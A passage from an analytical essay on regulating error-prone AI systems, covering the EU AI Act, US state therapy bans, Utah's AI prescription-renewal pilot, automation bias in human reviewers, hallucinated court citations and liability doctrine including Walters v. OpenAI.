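Harm that cannot be undone weakens the case for releasing a product and correcting it later, because the correction only helps the next patient.

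The formula adds up gains and losses across everyone, so a risk to the mother counts the same as a risk to her child. But only the mother chose to ask the chatbot. A regulator should therefore restrict a use sooner when it endangers people who did not choose it.

### A recipe, a news summary, a benefits decision and a drug dose

| Use | Likely harm from a bad error | Can it be undone? | Will the user notice? | Did the person harmed choose the system? |
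|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | A spoiled dinner | Yes | Usually, by tasting | Usually |
| News summary | A false belief or a damaged reputation | Partly | Rarely, without opening the article | Readers did, people in the story did not |
| Benefits decision | Months without income | Partly, on appeal | Only if the agency gives reasons | No |
| Drug dose | Lasting injury or death | Often not | Rarely | Not if the patient is a child |

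Restrictions should target specific dangers, because "cooking" is too broad a category to regulate. Most recipes need no restriction, but home bottling is an exception. Beans bottled without enough heat can contain botulinum toxin, which can kill and which a cook may be unable to see, smell or taste. A provider could have its system give only bottling times that a food safety agency has published.

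A ban on news summaries would also be too broad. The people named in a story most need protection, and a narrower rule would protect most of them. The system should not make a damaging claim about anyone unless the article it summarises contains that claim. The Munich court expected Google to compare its output with its sources in much the same way.

An AI system that decides benefits claims should be licensed only with conditions, because some of the harm from a wrong refusal can't be undone. The agency can pay arrears after a successful appeal, but it can't give a family back the flat they lost in the meantime. The applicant also didn't choose the software and may not know why it rejected her. One sensible condition would let the system approve claims by itself but send every proposed refusal to an official, since losing some public money to a wrong approval is less harmful than making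 someone homeless.

Some questions about drug doses have all the features that justify a restriction. The maximum daily dose of a common painkiller doesn't need one, because it is printed on the packet. But a system that calculates a dose of heart medicine for a 12-kilogram child should be a tested product or a tool for professionals.

### The EU's two lists

The EU's AI Act prohibits some practices and allows high-risk uses on conditions. Most of the prohibitions have little to do with error. For example, the act bans authorities and companies from using social scores to treat people unfairly because of unrelated behaviour, even if the scores are perfectly accurate. It bans a few other practices partly because they are unreliable, such as inferring employees' emotions from their faces.

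The original prohibitions have applied since February 2025. In 2026 the EU added bans aimed at AI-generated child sexual abuse material and at sexual images made without the consent of the people in them. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says the new bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

Benefits decisions are on the high-risk list. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, includes access to essential services among the listed fields, along with employment, education and migration. The duties for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, moving the deadline to December 2027, according to the law firm Cooley. Until then, an applicant whom software wrongly refuses has to rely on older laws, such as those on data protection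 and administrative appeals.

Recipes and ordinary news summaries are on neither list. Drug dosing software can count as high-risk, but only if a company sells it as a medical device.

### Therapy bans, usage policies and liver tests

Two American states restricted AI therapy in 2025. Illinois allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Nevada bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care, with fines of up to $15,000.

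The reasons for these laws fit the criteria, since a suicide cannot be undone and someone in a crisis is less able to notice bad advice. But both laws depend heavily on how a company describes its product. A general chatbot can still talk to a depressed teenager if nobody advertises it as a therapist, while a company that has tested a therapy program and wants to describe it honestly cannot offer it in the state.

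OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 forbids "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Some users took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions. OpenAI said the model's behaviour had not changed, and less than three months later it launched ChatGPT Health. The policy mostly limits what customers may build or do with OpenAI's models. It would bar a start-up from selling automated diagnoses with no doctor involved, but it doesn't stop a parent from asking ChatGPT about a dose.

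In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that some of Google's AI Overviews gave misleading health information. One listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for differences such as age and sex, so someone with liver disease could have mistaken a worrying result for a healthy one. Google then removed the overviews for some of these searches, but the newspaper found that slightly different wording still brought up similar summaries. Blocking particular phrases is quick, but users can easily get around the block by accident. Barring overviews for all questions about interpreting test results would protect users better, but it would also remove many correct summaries.

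### Prescriptions by stages in Utah

Utah has instead tried letting a company do something the rules forbid, on a small scale at first and on a larger scale if the results are good. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for one company for up to 12 months at a time. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions, and the service opened in January 2026.

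The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed text despite its title, describes how an AI system renews prescriptions. A patient proves who she is and photographs her pill bottle. The system checks pharmacy records for a newer prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may renew only drugs on an agreed list of about 190. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Medical Economics (2026) reported a fee of $4 per renewal.

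Under the original terms, a doctor had to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor would check every renewal after it was sent, and after that only 5% to 10% each month. The state has since tightened the first step. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250 renewals before it can move to the second, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so a good record with allergy pills no longer exempts blood thinners from prior approval.

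A licensed doctor's name is on every prescription. Participating companies must also carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI's errors, or self-insure, before they enrol a patient. The office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, which matches two of the criteria above.

The list of drugs shows how hard it is to apply those criteria in advance. It originally included flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a habit-forming sedative found in headache pills. The state removed both after the pilot began. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) states that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests, but it also recommends requiring recent test results for several drugs on the list, including the blood thinner apixaban. The list also includes ibuprofen,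 which increases the risk of bleeding when taken with apixaban. The memo therefore proposes that the system ask about such painkillers before each renewal and send anyone who has recently started one to a doctor.

Utah is already extending the method. In September 2026 Nolla Health launched a pilot in which AI issues *first* prescriptions, for acne creams and gels. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a doctor must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, and that the system will then prescribe by itself for 500 more, subject to a doctor's later review. It can choose only from approved treatments and excludes severe acne. The harm from a wrong acne cream is usually mild and visible, so this may be a safer use than some of the renewals, even though it involves starting a treatment rather than continuing one.

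A state cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed FDA review. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the renewals, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### The first five months

The state published early results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The system referred the other 28% to doctors, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

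For every 1,000 requests, the system would have renewed 720 prescriptions if it had acted alone. In about 65 of those cases, the doctor wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. Another 87 patients would have waited for a doctor unnecessarily.

A second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, and at least one of the two was satisfied in 97% of all recommended renewals. That figure overstates the system's performance because nobody seems to have rechecked the renewals that the first doctor approved, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. The state says in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other, which suggests that some of the disagreement reflects differences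 between doctors.

Doctronic's original agreement lists how often its system agrees with doctors as a benchmark but gives no pass mark, so it isn't clear what rate would have been good enough. For a later pilot with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's system would have failed that test with either 91% or 97%. A pass mark fixed in advance, like the one for IDx-DR, prevents a regulator from choosing a standard afterwards to fit the result.

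Agreement is also only an indirect measure of safety. The American College of Physicians, a professional body for internal medicine specialists, objected in a letter that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. The doctors judged each case on the information the system had collected, so they could easily miss a symptom it had failed to ask about.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot. This is reassuring about the arrangement in which a doctor approves everything, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen without a doctor. Even 250 renewals without a serious incident would show only that such incidents probably occur in fewer than 1.2% of renewals.

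### The case against restrictions

People who cannot get help elsewhere lose the most from a ban. The Utah office's memo cites an estimate that 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider. It also cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of this problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. His figure includes people who can't afford their medicine, and a quick renewal doesn't help them much. But running out of blood pressure pills because the next appointment is two months away is dangerous.

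The memo points out that covering doctors often approve ordinary renewals in batches with little review, and that pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from pharmacy records alone. Requiring the AI system to see a patient's full medical record would hold it to a higher standard than these doctors and pharmacists. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, without requiring either. But it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient, and missing information matters most in long-term illness.

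The other argument against bans is that people get around them without trying. If Illinois bans a tested therapy program, some people who would have used it will describe the same problems to a general chatbot, as many already do. The ban still does some good, because it stops clinics from replacing therapists with software and companies from selling chatbots as treatment. But a state will overestimate how much harm it has prevented if it counts only the products it has kept off the market.

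### The case for restrictions

Critics reply that a shortage of doctors doesn't make software safe. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the board's argument that a renewal requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making", because a doctor may need to change the dose or notice a new side effect. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still approving every renewal. This was a fair answer for the first phase, but it didn't address the board's worry about the later phases.

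Urgent need can make a restriction more important, because desperate buyers are poor judges of quality. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2025) recounts how developers built hundreds of AI tools for overloaded hospitals in the early months of COVID-19, some in under four weeks. Studies later found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools and concluded that none was ready for real patients, though hospitals were already using some.

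Lack of access to other help doesn't by itself settle whether a system should be used, because the people with the most to gain may also be the most exposed to its errors. In the dosing example, suppose a right answer is worth €200 to a parent with no doctor to call. The chatbot should answer if the expected harm stays at €90. But this parent may also have nobody to catch a mistake and may get treatment late. If no errors are caught and delay doubles the harm, the expected harm rises to €200 per answer and cancels the gain.

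Staged permission risks what the Stanford health policy scholar Michelle Mello calls "scope creep" in a commentary that TechTarget describes. Once a system is in place, its maker may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs to the list if the system proves safe, and his co-founder has said that the company could tune it to approve more renewals. Both changes might be justified, but each would make the earlier results a weaker guide, so the system needs new tests each time a restriction is loosened.

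### Evidence that would decide a case

For any disputed use, a regulator needs to know how often the system makes dangerous errors on questions from real users, how many of those errors people catch, and what users would do if the system refused to help. To learn the last of these, a provider could follow up with a sample of users the system had refused to help, with their consent, and count how many reached a professional, turned to another chatbot or gave up.

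A fair trial of AI therapy would compare people using a purpose-built program with people using a general chatbot and people on a waiting list. Illinois would be right to ban the program if its users did worse than people on the waiting list, and should license it if they did better. If only the general chatbot made people worse, the state would be restricting the wrong product.

Utah could have measured the benefit of AI prescription renewals early in its pilot. If 30% of patients normally run out of their medicine and the system reduced this to 25%, a trial could probably detect the difference with about 1,250 patients in each group, as many as the original agreement covered in its first two phases. Patients who choose an AI service may differ from those who don't, so the state would have had to offer places by lottery. Instead, it postponed most measurements of benefit until later phases,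 and it acknowledges on its page about the pilot that it does not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

Detecting rare harm requires far more data. If ordinary renewals led to serious harm once in 1,000 cases and the AI system doubled that rate, a trial would need about 23,500 renewals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, which is more than a small pilot can provide. A regulator could reasonably let the system renew allergy pills after a small trial, because even a doubled risk would do little damage. It could still require a doctor's approval for blood thinners until several states had pooled their results.

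## Human review as a condition of use

When an AI system renews a prescription for a blood thinner, a doctor's approval makes the patient safer only if the doctor notices the system's mistakes. Many rules rely on this kind of human review. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and courts expect lawyers to check whatever an AI system drafts for them.

If a system gives *N* answers with an error rate of *p*, and reviewers catch a share *d* of the errors, the number that remain is

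*N* × *p* × (1 − *d*).

The hypothetical service gives a million answers a day and gets 20,000 wrong. Reviewers who caught 70% of the errors would miss 6,000 a day. If 1% of errors did serious harm, review would reduce serious harms from 200 a day to 60. Reviewing every answer, at one minute each, would require about 2,100 reviewers working eight-hour days.

To catch an error, a reviewer has to check the answer and recognise that it is wrong. A reviewer who checks three-quarters of the answers and recognises 93% of the errors in them catches about 70% of all errors, the same share as one who checks every answer and recognises 70% of the errors. To catch more errors, the first reviewer needs a reason to check more often, and the second needs better evidence for judging the answers.

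### Why a better system can have weaker review

Suppose half of the service's errors are crude, such as a drug that doesn't exist, and half are plausible, such as a dose that is slightly too high. Reviewers catch 95% of the crude errors and 45% of the plausible ones, so they catch 70% of all errors. The provider then releases a new version that makes no crude errors.

| | Old version | New version | New version, less careful reviewers |
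|---|---|---|---|
| Errors a day | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 70% | 45% | 40% |
| Errors that remain | 6,000 | 5,500 | 6,000 |

The system's error rate has halved, but the number of errors reaching users has fallen by only 8%, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. If they became slightly less careful, the improvement would disappear.

Reviewers, like users, may check a more accurate system less carefully. A reviewer who reads 480 answers a day would encounter about ten errors at an error rate of 2%, but only about one at 0.2%. After weeks of approving nearly everything, she has little reason to expect a mistake in the next answer. Excessive reliance on a machine, which psychologists call automation bias, leads people to follow wrong advice and overlook problems the machine did not flag.

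### Doctors who receive wrong advice

There is good evidence that people are worse at rejecting plausible errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise their own. The system helped overall, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

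In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may also have been harder. But as systems improve, a larger share of their remaining errors will probably look convincing.

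Training doesn't make doctors immune to automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Half received ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations on six written cases, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. The physicians could ignore the recommendations, but about 70% used them, according to NEJM Clinician.

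The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy to significantly below its baseline, which suggests that flawed advice is worse.

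*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a more encouraging trial, in which general cardiologists used AMIE, a medical AI system. They reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. They usually spotted the hallucinations, and assessments made with AMIE contained fewer errors overall than those made without it. The 6.5% figure may leave out hallucinations that the cardiologists missed, because it comes from their own reports.

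*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists adopted the error and lost accuracy in 12 of them, so rare errors don't always get past reviewers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. It also found that time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent but may have made its effects more severe, which matters for a reviewer with one minute per answer.

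The largest success is in breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common in the AI-supported group.

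One possible explanation is that radiologists and pathologists look at the same image as the system and can check its output against it. That isn't always enough to catch errors, and Sánchez also describes a mammography experiment in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. The researchers had first shown them ten cases with correct suggestions, which gave them a reason to trust the system.

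### Reviewers who lose their skill

Reviewers usually need to be able to do the task themselves. Cook points out that experienced programmers can fairly easily find the mistakes in code they could have written themselves, while a non-programmer shouldn't use AI to write code for a safety-critical system. If people stop practising because the system does the work, they may become worse at reviewing it.

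A 2025 study of 19 endoscopists in Poland suggests that routine use of AI can make doctors worse at detecting growths without it. Before they began using AI routinely, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Sánchez treats this as a signal that needs further testing, since a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

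*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss of skill in Norway. The trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of colonoscopies before that period and 30.0% after it. Some of the less experienced endoscopists did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small loss.

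The timing may explain the difference. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, which would help doctors who stop using AI. But a reviewer works with AI every day, so the Polish result is more relevant to review.

### Invented citations in court

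Court filings are a natural experiment in human review. Lawyers already had a duty to check what they file, and looking up whether a case exists takes only a minute or two. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about hallucinated material, mostly fake citations. In December 2025 it contained about 712 decisions, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By late November 2026 it contained 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

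The quarterly number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Even so, the first nine months of 2026 had more cases than all earlier years combined. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, so it is not evidence that lawyers have become more careful. The errors may also be getting harder to find. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's observation that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law.

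Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. Entries involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 158 of the 587 record a payment. The median payment is $3,000 and the largest is $110,204, though some of these sums include legal fees. The database also records a professional sanction in 116 entries. In one case the court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said that she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming.

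A duty to review AI output doesn't ensure that anyone reviews it. In *Garner v. Kadince*, a Utah case, an unlicensed law clerk took a fake citation from ChatGPT, and neither lawyer read the petition before filing it. The sanction was $1,000. Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher, notes that such filings continue despite court orders on AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

The count cannot show how often review fails, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a guide from a legal software company, compares about 955 American cases in an earlier version of the database with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since the start of 2023. That is about 1 in 41,000, but many of those lawsuits presumably involved no AI. The rate would be about 1 in 420 if lawyers used AI in 1% of the lawsuits, and about 1 in 10,500 if they used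 it in 25%.

The database also leaves out fake citations that no court noticed and those that lawyers removed before filing. The number of cases could therefore rise even as lawyers became better at checking, because more of them were using AI. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

Scientific papers provide a better denominator, because *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them. It conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Preprint moderation and journal publication processes caught only a fraction of them, although a reference is as easy to look up as a court case.

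### When checking costs too much

A lawyer who uses an AI system to write a brief has to check that each cited case exists and that it supports her argument. Suppose the brief cites 20 cases and would take her ten hours to research and write herself. She can catch invented cases by looking each one up, which takes two minutes per case, or 40 minutes in total. To catch misused cases, she has to read each one closely, which takes half an hour per case, or ten hours in total, so she might as well have written the brief herself.

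People also rely on AI more when its output is harder to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that explanations reduce excessive reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. If checking takes about as much work as the task, a busy reviewer is likely to approve the output without checking it properly.

Under the cost-loss rule, review is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* exceeds the cost of checking one answer, where *p* is the error rate, *d* is the share of errors that reviewers catch, and *L* is the average harm from an uncaught error. If a check takes one minute and costs €0.50, review at the service is worthwhile when *L* is more than about €36. If the error rate fell to 0.2% and the catch rate to 40%, *L* would have to exceed €625. Improving a system can therefore make review uneconomic for ordinary questions while leaving it worthwhile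 for those where an error could do serious harm.

Reviewers can also change right answers into wrong ones. If a service gives a million answers a day with an error rate of 0.2%, reviewers who catch 40% of the errors would correct 800 a day. If they also made 1 in 1,000 of the right answers wrong, they would add 998 errors, and the service would be more accurate without them. Review could still be justified if the errors it removed were much more harmful than the ones it added.

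Some AI systems may have reached this point on written medical cases. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which doctors working with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources but did not clearly outperform AI alone. Both trials used prepared cases. In a clinic, someone also has to examine the patient and notice what the written description leaves out.

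A provider can stop reviewing answers about film trivia when review costs more than it saves. If reviewing answers about drug doses is expensive or ineffective, that is a reason to restrict this use until the system is more accurate.

### Making review more effective

Attaching a source to each claim makes it quicker to check. In the dermatology study, the system was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians who rated its sources thought at least one supported its answer, and on 65.8% when they did not. A missing or irrelevant source is therefore a good reason to distrust an answer, but a convincing source is not enough reason to accept one, as the physicians who abandoned their own right answers found. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article which found that legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated 17%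 to 33% of the time.

Software can check that every citation exists, without lapses in attention. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit, that compare AI's legal work with real court records. Such tools can catch invented cases, but recognising a weak argument built on real cases takes a lawyer's judgement.

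In the hypothetical service, an automatic check that removed all 10,000 crude errors would still leave 5,500 plausible ones after human review. The larger gain would come from letting reviewers spend the time saved on the plausible errors. If this raised their catch rate for those errors from 45% to 65%, 3,500 would remain.

Reviewers can also choose their own answer before seeing the system's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces excessive reliance, but it takes as long as working unaided, and the dermatologists who did it still gave up 17 of their 48 right answers. A hospital could require this step for a random sample of cases, which would also give doctors regular practice without AI.

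A provider can measure how many errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors among the answers they check, as the researchers in Pakistan did. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. If a reviewer catches 70 of 100 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably between 61% and 79%. For a reviewer who normally sees one real error a day, adding nine planted errors a day would provide 100 tests in just over two working weeks and give her a reason to stay alert.

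Errors planted to test reviewers have to be as plausible as the system's real ones, or the test will overstate the catch rate. The provider must also remove any planted errors that reviewers miss, before they reach a user. A regulator that makes human review a condition of use could then require a minimum catch rate for each kind of dangerous error.

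## Liability for errors no one could prevent

Even careful reviewers miss some errors, and a few of these injure people or cost them money. A provider sued over such an error can argue that no known method removes every error, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the provider was at fault.

### The unavoidability defence

The defence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No known method removes all errors from a system that answers a useful range of questions.
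2. The provider therefore could not have prevented this error.
3. A company is at fault only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented.
4. The provider is therefore not at fault.

The second premise is the weak one because it doesn't follow from the first. Locked doors would have prevented many burglaries, even though police can't prevent all of them. The hypothetical service would have avoided more than three-quarters of its errors by abstaining on 10% of questions, though it would also have withheld many right answers.

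The provider chose to release the service for that use and to have it answer that share of questions, though the remaining errors may have been unavoidable after those choices. Similarly, a court can still ask why a driver was going so fast on an icy road, even if she could not have stopped in time.

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) describes AI decisions as inherently imperfect, like human ones. Even a good driver will probably miss a red light at some point, but she can't escape liability by proving that nearly all drivers do.

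None of this proves that the provider was at fault, since releasing a fallible system can be a good decision. A court needs a way to tell good release decisions from bad ones.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The best-known attempt to define how much care is reasonable comes from an American case of 1947, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, about a barge that broke loose and sank in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the loss it would cause (*L*). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

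*B* < *PL*.

This is the farmer's cost-loss rule, except that the loss falls on someone else. The formula makes the comparison explicit, but juries rarely see it and usually have to decide what a reasonable person would have done.

Suppose that one in 10,000 answers about drug interactions puts a user in hospital, at a cost of €20,000. The expected harm is €2 per answer. Looking up each pair of drugs in a database would cost €0.05 per answer and prevent 80% of the injuries, which saves €1.60, so a provider that skipped this step would be negligent. That leaves €0.40 of expected harm. If a pharmacist also checked every answer, this would cost €2 and save another €0.36, so the provider may leave it out. (Britain's ALARP rule is stricter and might require the pharmacist as well.)

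Abstaining is also a precaution, and its main drawback is that users lose right answers. Suppose a right answer is worth €5 to a user, and the 2% of questions the model is least sure about account for half of the remaining injuries. For every 100 questions, declining those two would withhold answers worth at most €10 and prevent €20 of expected harm. A provider that answered them anyway would be negligent, even if nobody could have built a more accurate model. Declining all 100 would withhold answers worth about €500 to prevent €40 of expected harm, so it is reasonable to offer the service for this use.

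Hyperdimensional's sceptical essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether releasing a system that can do so many kinds of work can be negligent. One answer is to apply the formula to each use separately, as in this example. Evidence would be hard to get, because only the provider is likely to know which questions cause the injuries.

### Flawed bottles and rabies vaccine

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable however careful it was, and some companies already have to pay for errors they could not have prevented. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that American law recognises three kinds of defect, which are defects in manufacture, in design and in warnings. The rule is strictest for manufacturing defects. A bottler cannot make every bottle perfect, but it has to pay when a flawed one explodes in a customer's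 hand.

A model that hallucinates is working as its developer built it, whereas a flawed bottle departs from its design, though both are rare bad results of a process that usually works. Claimants therefore tend to attack the model's design. In lawsuits over harm to users' mental health, McGuireWoods reports, plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's GPT-4o was defective because safer designs were feasible, such as one that refused or ended conversations about self-harm. Someone injured by a false answer could similarly argue that the chatbot should have declined to answer.

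American law exempts some dangerous products from strict liability. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, set out strict product liability in section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Comment k to that section covers "unavoidably unsafe products". Its main example is the rabies vaccine, which could cause serious injuries, but untreated rabies kills. Such a product isn't defective if its benefit justifies the known danger and it is properly prepared and carries a proper warning. Courts disagree about whether this exception covers all prescription drugs or only those whose makers can justify the danger case by case.

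A chatbot provider could also claim the comment k exception, but it would have trouble meeting the conditions. Doctors give rabies vaccine to people at risk of rabies, so the people exposed to the vaccine's dangers also benefit from it. A provider would have to show a similar benefit to people who ask about drug interactions, and could not count the convenience to people who look up cinema times. A drug's warning also names particular dangers, and a doctor usually decides whether the patient should take the drug, whereas most chatbots carry only a general warning and no one in a doctor's role decides who should use them. Comment k also protects a maker only from strict liability, so a careless maker can still be liable for negligence.

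### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group on whose board he sat. After several failed attempts, he got a summary that said Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. ChatGPT had made up the accusation, and Riehl worked this out within 90 minutes. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three independent reasons.

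The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact. He had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and knew from experience that it invented things. The lawsuit was also more recent than the model's data. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that Riehl admitted he hadn't believed the accusation.

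Cason also found no fault, because Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors were "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut this. As a public figure, he also had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The company's efforts to reduce errors also weighed against a finding of actual malice.

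Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

Walters's most ambitious argument was that OpenAI had been negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all", whatever care it took, without being liable for every mistake. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* reports that she added that no case Walters cited had held a publisher negligent merely for knowing that it could make a mistake.

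That is a good answer to the broad claim, since every newspaper knows that it will print some errors. But Walters could have claimed more narrowly that OpenAI should have trained ChatGPT to decline requests about lawsuits filed after its data ended. This was perhaps possible, and users would have lost only invented summaries. Walters presented no evidence that it was feasible in 2023, so the court didn't have to consider it. Thyagarajan reports in *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* that the court did find OpenAI had taken reasonable care in "designing and releasing" ChatGPT, so a company that released a system carelessly could presumably lose.

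A commentary from the think tank AEI (2025) welcomes the ruling because it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors. The point about warnings is less convincing, because experiments have found that general warnings do little to stop people relying on wrong answers. Goldman, a law professor, also points out that if warnings are enough to defeat defamation claims, nobody can win one against a chatbot provider. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that the court's assumption about readers will hold as people come to trust AI more.

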